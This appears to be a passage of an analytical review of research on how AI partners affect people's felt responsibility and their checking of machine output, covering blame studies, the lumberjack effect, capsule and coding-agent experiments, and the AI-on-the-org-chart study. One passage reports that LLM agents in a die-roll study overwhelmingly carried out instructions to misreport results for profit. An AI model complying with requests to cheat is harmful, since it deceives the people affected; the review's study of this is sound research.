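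The study with 601 people compared how they judged themselves and another person, a bank employee called Jo. People assigned themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they assigned Jo, whether the partner was a human or an AI. An AI partner, rather than a human one, added 9 points to Jo's share and 10 to the participant's own. These look more like two separate effects of about the same size than like the AI effect overcoming people's habit of excusing themselves, which is how Nyilasy and colleagues present the result. A participant with an AI partner accepted roughly as much responsibility (55.6) as Jo received with a human one (55.1).

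Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy. People regard an AI as bound by its programming, its guardrails and its assigned role, so they think the human had the real freedom to choose. In the study with 602 people, participants also divided points for autonomy between the team members. The human received 70 to 72 points when teamed with an AI and about 53 when teamed with a human colleague. In a statistical model, this difference accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI partner raised the human's responsibility. Two other explanations had little support. AI partners did not make people feel a greater threat to their self-worth, and although people saw much less of a mind in the AI, this did not account for how they divided responsibility.

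Autonomy is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is only correlational because the researchers never varied how much autonomy the AI had. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, on the same kind of slider, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer. The cases were also hypothetical, all four studies used the same kind of bank, and the researchers did not publicly register their hypotheses and analyses in advance for any of them. The effect appeared in all four studies, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, though the first study alone would not be very convincing (p = 0.036).

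A bigger problem is that the slider divides a fixed total, so any responsibility people withhold from the AI goes to the human. If the officer thinks software can't be responsible for anything, she will move the slider towards herself when her partner is an AI, even if she feels exactly as responsible as she would with a colleague. Hinds and colleagues had people rate their own responsibility on a separate scale, and the ratings were about the same with human and robot partners. Their task was very different, and so were the robots of 2004, but this is what we would expect if the type of partner affects how people divide responsibility and not how much of it they feel.

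The first study is a partial check on this. Its slider ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", without naming the partner, and its effect was the smallest of the four. But it also used one question where the others used three, so the difference is weak evidence.

### Why both findings can hold

Faas and colleagues kept the AI and changed how much it left to the person. Nyilasy and colleagues never specified who had the final say, and changed whether the partner was an AI. An example with four loan officers shows that the results are compatible. Two of them make the decision after receiving advice, and two approve a decision that is already complete. In each pair, one officer works with an AI and one with a colleague. Their felt responsibility could look like this, with invented numbers:

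| | Officer decides after advice | Officer approves a finished decision |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is an AI | 80 | 50 |
| Partner is a colleague | 70 | 40 |

Felt responsibility falls from left to right as the officer goes from making decisions to approving them, as it did for the drone overseers. It rises from the bottom row to the top because the partner is an AI instead of a colleague, as it did in the bank stories. The officer who approves an AI's decisions feels less responsible than one who makes her own, but more responsible than one who approves a colleague's.

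In the invented numbers, the AI adds 10 points in both columns, but there is reason to doubt that the effect is the same in both. If people hold the human responsible because they think she was free to choose, telling them that the AI had the final say should weaken the effect or even reverse it. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing this. People who read that a bank employee has "teamed up" with an AI probably imagine the employee in charge, so the existing studies may be better evidence for the left column than for the right.

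Most of this question could be settled by an experiment that compared human and AI partners, each both advising and deciding, and had participants rate each party's responsibility separately. Hinds and colleagues came closest. They varied both the kind of partner and its rank, but the rank carried no authority. The drone experiment is a better guide to the case of an officer who must approve an AI's decisions, because its participants did a task and then judged their own part in it.

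### Distance and deniability

So far the person has been looking back at a failure, but people can also use a machine to avoid feeling responsible for something they are about to do. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, calls a computer interface that makes this possible a "moral buffer", because it lets people distance themselves from the ethical side of their actions. She distinguishes this from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their self-censure in order to behave badly. The buffer is the device or procedure between people and their actions, and it can make disengagement easier.

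Some of Cummings's examples involve physical distance, such as a missile that an operator can launch from over 1,000 miles away. Others involve only a recommendation. Hospitals use a system called APACHE to judge when further treatment of a patient would be futile. Its designers wanted doctors to treat it as a consultation tool. Cummings fears that overworked staff who have seen it be right many times will accept its output by default, and then tell themselves that the computer decided to turn off life support. The system would then be deciding in practice while formally only advising, and the staff would have some reason to welcome the change.

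She did not test her paper's argument on users of such systems. Much of its support comes from research on people, including Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which far more participants refused to give electric shocks when the victim was close by than when he was out of sight. Later work on sense of agency fits her idea. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, people who carry out orders feel less agency than people who choose freely, and people who give orders also feel less agency than when they act for themselves. Ordering an action may therefore weaken the sense of agency of both the person who gives the order and the person who carries it out.

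The best behavioural evidence comes from Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make money by reporting higher numbers than they rolled. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a machine. Those who delegated gave their instructions in one of three ways:

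| How the participant reported | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Report each roll | About 95% |
| Machine with rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Choose one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly dishonest or always six | About 50% |
| Machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

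Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Writing the rule "if I roll a 1, report a 6" puts the lie into words, whereas someone can turn a dial towards profit without specifying how the machine should achieve it. Köbis and colleagues think vaguer instructions make cheating morally easier, because people can profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it.

The percentages probably exaggerate the differences between conditions, because people were more likely to count as honest by chance in some conditions than in others. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would count as honest about 14% of the time, which is close to the observed figure. A person choosing at random among the three sets of examples would count as honest about 33% of the time. Köbis and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of the reported numbers, and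 the main findings held, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

In a second study, with 801 people, one group again reported their own rolls, but everyone else could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, whichever kind of machine they were offered, although the researchers had expected more people to delegate to the vaguer ones. Those who delegated cheated at almost the same rates as people in the first study who had to delegate. It seems that people used a moral buffer once they had one, but didn't seek it out.

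In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. By their own classification, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same proportion as with explicit rules. The study found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. This counts against the idea that people feel less responsible simply because they have handed a task to an AI. However, none of the studies measured felt responsibility directly. Köbis and colleagues infer people's moral discomfort about cheating from how they behaved.

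Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avert a probable loss for everyone. The incentives are different in this game because a player who sends a selfish agent risks sharing in the loss.

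In the third die-roll study, human and machine agents differed much more in their behavior than in the instructions they received. When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents reported honestly, even though they lost money by doing so. The machines, which ran on GPT-4 and later on GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But someone who asks another human to cheat has to get the request past a person who may also feel responsible for the result, and these machines posed no such obstacle.

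## Do people check less when the AI decides?

How responsible people feel for a decision may not match how carefully they check it. A loan officer may feel fully responsible for a letter but approve it without reading the file, because the AI has been right all week. Researchers therefore have to observe checking directly, usually by planting an error in a machine's output and recording who looks for it and who finds it. In these experiments, people tend to check faster, and sometimes less completely, as a machine takes over more of the task. The largest change seems to come when the machine first offers an answer. There is less evidence that people miss more errors when the machine goes from advising to deciding.

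### The lumberjack effect

Some human-factors researchers expect a highly automated system to do better than a less automated one while it works and worse when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea, which they had tested in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated how closely the results followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1.

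| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

People who cite the lumberjack effect usually mean the second row. It corresponds to an afternoon when the bank's AI goes offline and the officer has to assess applications herself, so it isn't about checking. The third row, situation awareness, does involve checking. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system is doing, and the meta-analysis counted omission and commission errors as signs of reduced awareness. The results in this row were less consistent. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

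The meta-analysis also suggested that the damage is worst when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action, which at the bank would be the step from summarising the carpenter's file to recommending a denial. Among the six experiments that included this step, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them seem to have measured that performance, and both came from the same Berlin laboratory.

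A study of airline pilots by Sarter and Schroeder gives more direct evidence on following bad advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the study, in which pilots in a simulator dealt with ice forming on the wings or the tailplane. One aid only told them where the ice was, while another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right. When an aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, often because they followed it even though the aircraft's motion contradicted it. Performance fell more with the aid that recommended an action.

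### The dispute over realistic settings

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning counted only four experiments out of 18 that didn't use students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four experiments and Jamieson and Skraaning's own data from nuclear operators showed almost no loss of performance or awareness from automation. But for the icing study, their table includes only routine performance, so it leaves out what the pilots did when the aid was wrong.

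Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported the nuclear experiment in full. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a simulator of a whole power plant, with a computer system that did varying amounts of the work. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. Their workload and handling of failures did not change detectably.

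Wickens and colleagues object that the fault in this experiment was in a plant valve, while the automation worked as designed throughout. In the bank example, this is like a customer submitting a forged payslip, not the AI recommending the wrong decision, and there is no reason to expect a sound assistant to make people worse at handling the forgery. Wickens and colleagues also point out that the awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important, not what they were at the time, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

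The objection about the valve seems right to me, and it makes the nuclear experiment nearly irrelevant to whether people check a machine's output. But we still lack the evidence on professionals. The evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from students, with some support from the pilots.

### Wrong diagnoses in a space capsule

Manzey and colleagues designed their experiments to record checking directly. In the first, 56 engineering students in Berlin looked after a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When an alarm sounded, the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair, and keep the oxygen and pressure steady during the minute-long repair. The gauges stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the computer could record which ones each student checked.

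One group worked without an aid. The other three had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and how much it did after that differed by group. The experimenters warned these three groups that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. It then gave 18 correct diagnoses and, near the end, one wrong one.

| Group (14 students each) | What the aid did | Average time to the correct repair order | Students who misdiagnosed the last fault |
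|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing | Not comparable | 1 |
| Diagnosis | Named the fault | 28.3 seconds | 6 |
| Advice | Also listed the actions to take | 28.5 seconds | 7 |
| Approval | Also carried out the actions once the student confirmed | 20.9 seconds | 5 |

The approvers were about eight seconds faster than the other two groups with an aid, though all three received the same diagnoses. They may have saved some of that time on operating menus, but they also skipped part of the checking. For the most complex faults, students had to try out a control action to tell two possible causes apart, but approvers tended to look only at the gauges. Manzey and colleagues suggest that this habit carried over from repairs, which the approvers never had to carry out by hand.

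Yet the approvers did not make more commission errors. With 14 students per group, the experiment could have missed a large difference. If 5 students in one group followed the wrong diagnosis, 12 in another would have to follow it for the difference to be significant on an ordinary exact test. But having any aid clearly mattered. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted a wrong diagnosis of a fault that 13 of the 14 students without one identified correctly.

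The design also makes the similar error rates less surprising. The aid made its mistake in the diagnosis, which all three versions automated to the same degree. An AI can make the same bad estimate whether it labels the carpenter "high risk", recommends a denial or drafts the letter. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers who mean to support a decision often automate it unintentionally, because the AI replaces the person's own analysis. The Berlin results fit that argument. An officer who receives a finished assessment may have much less reason to make her own, whoever has the final say.

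None of the Berlin aids acted without consent, so the experiment compares aids that advise with aids that act once the person approves. It doesn't cover an AI that decides alone. Partly automated cars come closer, because the car steers while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed, but some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on.

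### Three explanations

Three things could explain why people might check less when a machine does more. The first is diffusion of responsibility, in which each party feels less responsible because the task is shared. The second is limited attention, in which people mean to check but stop paying attention because the output is nearly always right. The third is that people may judge that checking isn't worth the effort. All three explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

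| Explanation | What should reduce checking | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Another checker, human or machine | Making one person answerable for the result |
| Limited attention | Long runs of correct output, competing tasks | Surprises, such as a visible failure |
| Reasoned choice | Rare errors, low stakes, laborious checks | Frequent errors, high stakes, easy checks |

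### What a check is worth

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the reasoned choice. Suppose checking a file costs the officer $20 in time and effort, an error costs $4,000, the AI gets 1% of files wrong, and a check catches 80% of errors. A check then saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $4,000, or $32, on average. The officer may feel responsible for only part of the loss from an error, so we multiply the $32 by that share, her felt responsibility.

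| AI's error rate | Her felt responsibility | Value of a check to her | Does she check, at a cost of $20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $32.00 | Yes |
| 1% | 70% | $22.40 | Yes |
| 1% | 50% | $16.00 | No |
| 0.6% | 100% | $19.20 | No |

At a 1% error rate, she stops checking once her felt responsibility falls below 62.5%. If she feels fully responsible, she stops once the error rate falls below 0.625%. Real people are not this exact, but the calculation shows how a modest change in either could greatly affect behaviour.

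The table also shows that less checking is sometimes the right response to a better AI. In the last row, a check costs more than it saves, so the bank would want the officer to skip it. In the third row, the bank would want her to check, because it bears the whole loss and would gain $12 on average from each check she skips if she did it instead. The carpenter may want a check even in the last row. If a wrong denial also costs him $2,000 that the bank doesn't count, a check is worth $28.80 to him and the bank together.

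The same calculation applies to diffusion of responsibility. Suppose the bank adds a second officer, and each now feels 50% responsible. At a 1% error rate, neither checks, whereas one officer who felt fully responsible would have, so adding the second officer makes the bank less safe. For the same reason, moving the officer from deciding to approving could reduce her checking, even if the AI is no better than before, if she feels less responsible as an approver. The drone overseers felt less responsible when the AI left them one option.

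The officer doesn't know the AI's error rate. If it gets 1% of files wrong, she has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in 100 files, and if it gets 0.6% wrong, the chance is 55%. She could easily work for months without learning which rate her AI has, although the difference determines whether she should check. If she stops checking, she gets even less information. Manzey and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which people check less, nothing bad happens, and they take this as a reason to check even less.

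In several of the Berlin results, the students seem to have saved effort sensibly. Over time they stopped opening gauges that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93% of the ones they needed. They were most thorough when checking was easy, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for faults they could verify by reading two gauges and 91.1% for faults that also required control actions.

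An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, on nearly the same task, also fits. Its most automated aid waited for a fixed time, then carried out its plan unless the operator vetoed it. Participants with this aid spent more time cross-checking than those with a less automated one. The aid was going to wait even if they approved its plan quickly, so they lost little by checking. Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret. Still, it is a reason to doubt that people check less simply because a machine has more authority.

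### Looking without seeing

The reasoned-choice explanation is hard to reconcile with what happened when the Berlin aid was wrong. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every gauge they needed to refute it, so they had already done most of the work of checking but didn't benefit from it.

The time students spent on each gauge suggests why some missed the error. Those who caught it spent longer on each gauge than they had on earlier faults, as though they had noticed something wrong, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They ran a second experiment, with 88 new students and only the approval version of the aid, to test whether students took in what they looked at.

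This time the experimenters stopped the simulation just after each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the gauges had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary gauges. The other five had, but four of those couldn't correctly recall the readings, and three reported the normal nitrogen flow that the aid's diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and that student couldn't give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling what they had seen.

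Eleven people is a small sample, and what people recall afterwards is an imperfect guide to what they paid attention to. But students who had deliberately weighed the evidence and sided with the machine should have been able to say what the evidence was. The instructions may also have played a part. Manzey and colleagues had told the students to check, and students could comply by clicking on the gauges without paying attention to them. Attention is hard to enforce, so a bank that made its officers open every file before approving would have the same problem.

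In the second experiment, half of the students saw the aid fail once at the start of the session. The experimenters also varied how many correct diagnoses came before the final wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Accepted the wrong diagnosis, no earlier failure | Accepted the wrong diagnosis, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

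Seeing one failure reduced commission errors from about 20% to under 5%. In the longer sessions, students who had seen it also opened more of the necessary gauges (97% compared with 92%), and they kept this up after their trust in the aid had largely recovered. Attention can explain this because a failure is surprising, and reasoned choice can explain it because a failure is evidence that errors are more common than the student thought. The attention explanation also predicts that a longer run of correct output should make people less watchful. The left-hand column shows the opposite, if anything, but the difference was far from significant, and 20 diagnoses in a couple of hours are a poor substitute for months with a reliable system.

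### Approving a coding agent's work

An AI coding agent takes an instruction, changes a program on its own, and gives the result to a person who can accept it or ask for more work. That person is often an approver and may know much less about what the agent did than the Berlin students knew about their capsule.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. Much as in the calculation above, they said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time, uninterested in the task or confident in the AI. One had examined the output carefully at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some knew at the time that they weren't checking much, and one called it "more of a discipline problem".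 Others realised only afterwards, for example when a source that the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

These are recollections, and people can come up with a sensible-sounding reason after the fact. The second part of the study was an experiment in which 36 people who knew some Python used a coding agent to write six short functions. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality. One hidden defect was in a function that was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance that wasn't zero.

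Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got each time:

| What the participant did | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond running the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(In the other two successful tasks, participants found the defect by reading and editing the code.)

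Hardly anyone accepted the code without checking it, so most participants would have looked conscientious in a log of their activity. The biggest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In five further tasks, they had the evidence on the screen but didn't realise what it meant, much like the students who looked at a gauge and saw a normal reading.

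In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they also rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is consistent with people making a reasonable decision about how much to check and then misjudging how much their checks have told them, but not with people knowingly accepting a risk because a proper check isn't worth the trouble. Effort still mattered. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

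Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. Afterwards they did some extra checking in 91% of tasks, compared with 92% before, but the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks had become better targeted. Practice could explain some of this, as could a new suspicion, mentioned by one participant, that the experiment contained traps.

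A failed test seems to have made people more alert for a short time. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with the share of defects fixed ranging from 8% to 75%. The Berlin students kept up their checking for much longer after one failure. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the Berlin measure that stayed high was the number of gauges opened, and people can keep opening gauges after their attention has lapsed.

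Every participant in the coding experiment had the same agent with the same authority, so the experiment can't show whether they would have checked more if the agent had only suggested changes. One participant also said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Programmers may well be more careful with code their own customers will use.

### Does feeling less responsible lead to less checking?

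The diffusion explanation requires that felt responsibility falls and that checking falls as a result. None of these experiments tested both. Manzey and colleagues recorded checks in detail but didn't ask students how responsible they felt. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how confident and thorough they had been, which doesn't measure felt responsibility. Faas and colleagues measured responsibility for the drone crash, but everyone watched the same videos and had no further evidence to check.

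Douer and Meyer's factory experiment came closest, because the students' measured contribution and their own rating of it both fell with the better system. But a better system could reduce both without either affecting the other. The rectangle was also in plain view on every trial, so students never had to decide whether to seek out the evidence.

To isolate diffusion, an experimenter would have to change how responsible people feel while keeping the machine's accuracy and the time and effort of checking the same. One way is to tell some participants that a colleague will review their decisions and tell others that nobody will. If the first group checked less, and their lower felt responsibility accounted for the difference, that would be good evidence for diffusion. It would be evidence against diffusion if the first group felt less responsible but checked just as much.

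People who feel strongly responsible may still not check much if they lack the skill to do it. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. If the loan officer's checks caught only 17% of the AI's errors, a check would be worth $6.80 to her at the 1% error rate, even if she felt entirely responsible for every letter.

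## Does calling an AI an employee change how its work is checked?

A company can rename an AI without changing the work it does. The bank, for example, could call its "loan assistant" a "digital underwriter" and add it to the organisation chart. The best evidence on whether this affects checking is an experiment with managers in human resources (HR) and finance, which found no detectable difference on average. The name may have mattered in companies that already list AI systems on their charts, but that result is much less certain.

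### Five documents, three possible authors

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives. Of these, 31% said their leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart.

The researchers give the example of an imaginary AI employee called Heath Ledger, which handles a finance department's invoices. It has a job title and monthly performance reviews, and it can schedule invoices for payment, but a human manager must approve each payment before it goes out. A real AI employee would often get some authority along with its title, as this one does. The experiment separated the title from the authority by giving every manager the same job of reviewing and signing off.

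About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back to review five documents (job descriptions for those in HR, budgets for those in finance). The researchers had planted errors in the documents, and the managers had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The managers were randomly split into three groups, which saw the same drafts but read different accounts of where the drafts had come from.

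| Group | Who drafted the documents, according to the instructions |
|---|---|
| AI tool | The manager, using an AI tool that he or she had recently started using |
| AI employee | ALEX-3, an AI system that had been the manager's direct report for six months and was on the department's chart |
| Human employee | Alex, a person who had been the manager's direct report for six months and was on the department's chart |

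The measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of the errors that a manager flagged, with precision, the share of the flags that marked real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the documents contain ten errors and a manager flags six passages, four of them correctly, her recall is 0.4, her precision is 0.67 and her F1 score is 0.5. The managers in the tool group did about that well, catching 41% of the errors with an average F1 score of 0.48, so they had plenty of room to improve even without an AI employee.

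After the review, managers chose whether to ask for another reviewer. They also divided 100% of the accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the company's leadership.

### What the label did

Wiles and colleagues excluded 44 people who failed an attention check and analysed the other 813. The results below compare the ALEX-3 group with the tool group, for all managers and for those whose companies already had AI agents on a chart.

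| Outcome | All managers: tool group | All managers: effect of ALEX-3 | AI on the chart: tool group | AI on the chart: effect of ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

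None of the effects on all managers was statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the F1 score runs only from about −0.04 to +0.03, so a large average effect on review quality is unlikely, at least from a paragraph of instructions. However, about a quarter of the tool group couldn't correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents, which would dilute any difference between the groups.

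Most of the attention has gone to the right-hand columns, where the F1 score fell by 0.069 from 0.44, or about 16%, in companies with AI on the organization chart. These figures come from a March 2026 draft marked preliminary, but HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports the same 16% fall from the version published in July, along with little change for most managers.

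The F1 score measures how well managers checked, not how much they checked. The experiment did not report a count of checks like the Berlin students' clicks on gauges, so we don't know whether managers read less of each document or read the same pages less attentively. Recall fell, and precision also fell, from 0.70 to about 0.62. Reading fewer pages would have led managers to flag fewer errors, but there's no obvious reason why it would have made a larger share of their flags wrong.

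### How far to trust the subgroup

Which managers in the subgroup read about ALEX-3 was random, so the comparison between labels is fair. But companies weren't randomly chosen to put AI on their charts, and those that did were larger (31% had more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the others). More of their participants were also in the lowest of three ranks of management (43% compared with 30%). Any such difference might explain why the label mattered in this subgroup.

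Wiles and colleagues argue that the label has an effect only where it is credible, because a manager who has seen an AI listed on an actual org chart can take ALEX-3 seriously as an employee. They tested for the same pattern among daily AI users, technology companies and large firms and did not find it, which makes some alternative explanations less likely. They report no similar check for the managers' rank.

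The subgroup is also small, with about 190 people, or just over 60 per label, if its members returned for the experiment at the same rate as everyone else. The draft's plots show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones. The published standard errors imply 95% intervals of almost nothing to about 0.13 for the fall in the F1 score, and roughly 8 to 36 points for the rise in requests for review, so the evidence for the rise is considerably stronger. The evidence that the shift in accountability differed between the two kinds of company is the weakest of the three (p ≈ 0.06).

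Researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one by chance, so it matters whether they chose this one in advance. The public part of the study's registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists the outcomes and a planned sample of about 790, but it doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public. There is a sensible theoretical reason to look at this subgroup, but another experiment should confirm the result before companies rely on it.

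Many accounts of the study leave this out. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, report that managers found 18% fewer errors, and the summary on the website of their firm, Boston Consulting Group, doesn't limit this to the subgroup. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, repeats the figure as a finding about people in general. The 18% may refer to the subgroup's recall, which fell about 19%, by 0.071 from 0.37.

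Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that the ALEX-3 group was more worried about being replaced and had less trust in how companies would use AI. In the March draft, however, the label had no detectable effect on worry about jobs. The draft's evidence on trust is a survey correlation, with managers whose leaders called AI a teammate tending to trust the company's plans less. The label did increase the share of managers who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, by 11 percentage points from 58%.

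### What the human employee rules out

The instructions for the tool and ALEX-3 groups differed in more than a name. Managers in the tool group read that they had produced the drafts themselves with unfamiliar software, while managers in the ALEX-3 group read that they were reviewing the work of a subordinate they had known for six months. People might well check a subordinate's work differently from their own, whether the subordinate is a person or an AI.

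Alex, the human employee, had also drafted the documents without the manager, been there for six months, and appeared on the chart. If any of these facts alone made managers careless, they should have been careless with Alex's work too, but they were not. In companies with AI on the chart, the estimates for the human label were in the opposite direction, with an F1 score 0.052 higher than the tool group's and requests for costly review 14 points lower.

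These estimates probably exaggerate the contrast between Alex and ALEX-3. Each comes from a regression that lets one label's effect vary with the kind of company but holds the other label's effect constant. Since the two labels seem to have had opposite effects in companies with AI on the chart, this pushes the estimates apart. In a rough recalculation that lets both effects vary, ALEX-3's effect on the F1 score is about −0.055 instead of −0.069, and its effect on requests is about 19 points instead of 22. Alex's effects shrink to about +0.02 and −5 points.

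Wiles and colleagues also report a separate test of ALEX-3 against the human employee. This test shouldn't count as additional evidence, because it is the same regression as the comparison with the tool with a different reference group, which is why its key coefficients are identical.

The comparison with a human employee can't rule out explanations that apply only to machines. Six months of service might suggest that the company has tested the software, so managers may trust it more and check it less. Wiles told HCAMag that managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't assign them a bad AI employee. But if the managers in the study had thought ALEX-3 was more reliable than a tool, they should have wanted fewer second reviews, and they asked for more.

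### Whose mistake it would be

The other explanation is that managers felt the work was no longer theirs. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes an interview with a manager whose organisation had an AI agent called Kevin. The manager said that when there were errors, people asked, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" A mistake made with a spreadsheet would have been the user's.

The accountability ratings fit this explanation. In companies with AI on the chart, the ALEX-3 label shifted about nine points of accountability away from the manager, nearly all of them to the AI. According to Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026), Wiles has also suggested that managers could blame the technical team or the executives who had pushed for AI employees. The ratings show no sign of blame moving to executives, since the share assigned to leadership fell slightly,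 from 8% to about 5%. The technical team was not a named option.

The shares had to add up to 100%, which raises the same problem as the slider in the bank stories. Managers also answered after the review, so some may have noticed that they had done badly and looked for someone to share the blame with. In that case, poor checking would have caused the shift in accountability rather than the reverse.

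Still, this experiment comes closer than the Berlin or coding experiments to testing whether diffusion of responsibility reduces checking, because it measured both and kept the documents the same. But it doesn't show that the managers who gave up the most accountability also missed the most errors.

### Avoidance or prudence?

It is less clear that asking for another review is bad. Almost everyone asked for one when there was no penalty for doing so (98% of the comparison group), so Wiles and colleagues asked again with reward tickets at stake. A manager who requested a review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. A manager who declined kept the tickets she had.

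Under these rules, a manager who doubted her own review should have asked for help. In companies with AI on the org chart, the ALEX-3 group caught only about 30% of the errors on average, so most of its members probably stood to gain by asking, which made it the prudent choice. The share who made the right choice under the rules was about 17 points higher than in the tool group.

But when most people have done badly, anyone who asks more often will be right more often, whatever their reason. If managers asked out of prudence, we would expect them to be less confident in their reviews. The employee label had no clear effect on how confident they felt about signing off, and their requests matched their own assessments no better than the tool group's did. These results favour avoidance over prudence, but only weakly, because the confidence estimates are imprecise. Wiles also favours avoidance,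 and told HCAMag that the managers were "kicking it down the road."

However, the managers were offered another reviewer after they had finished, so the offer can't have caused the missed errors unless they expected it. In a company where a second review is always available, people might check even less than these managers did.

The cost to the company also depends on what the second reviewer finds. Suppose that reviewer catches 41% of the remaining errors, the same rate as the average manager in the tool group, and that managers' requests don't depend on how well they did.

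| Label, in companies with AI on the chart | Errors caught by the manager | Managers who ask for another review | Errors caught in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 37% | 50% | 50% |
| ALEX-3 | 30% | 72% | 51% |

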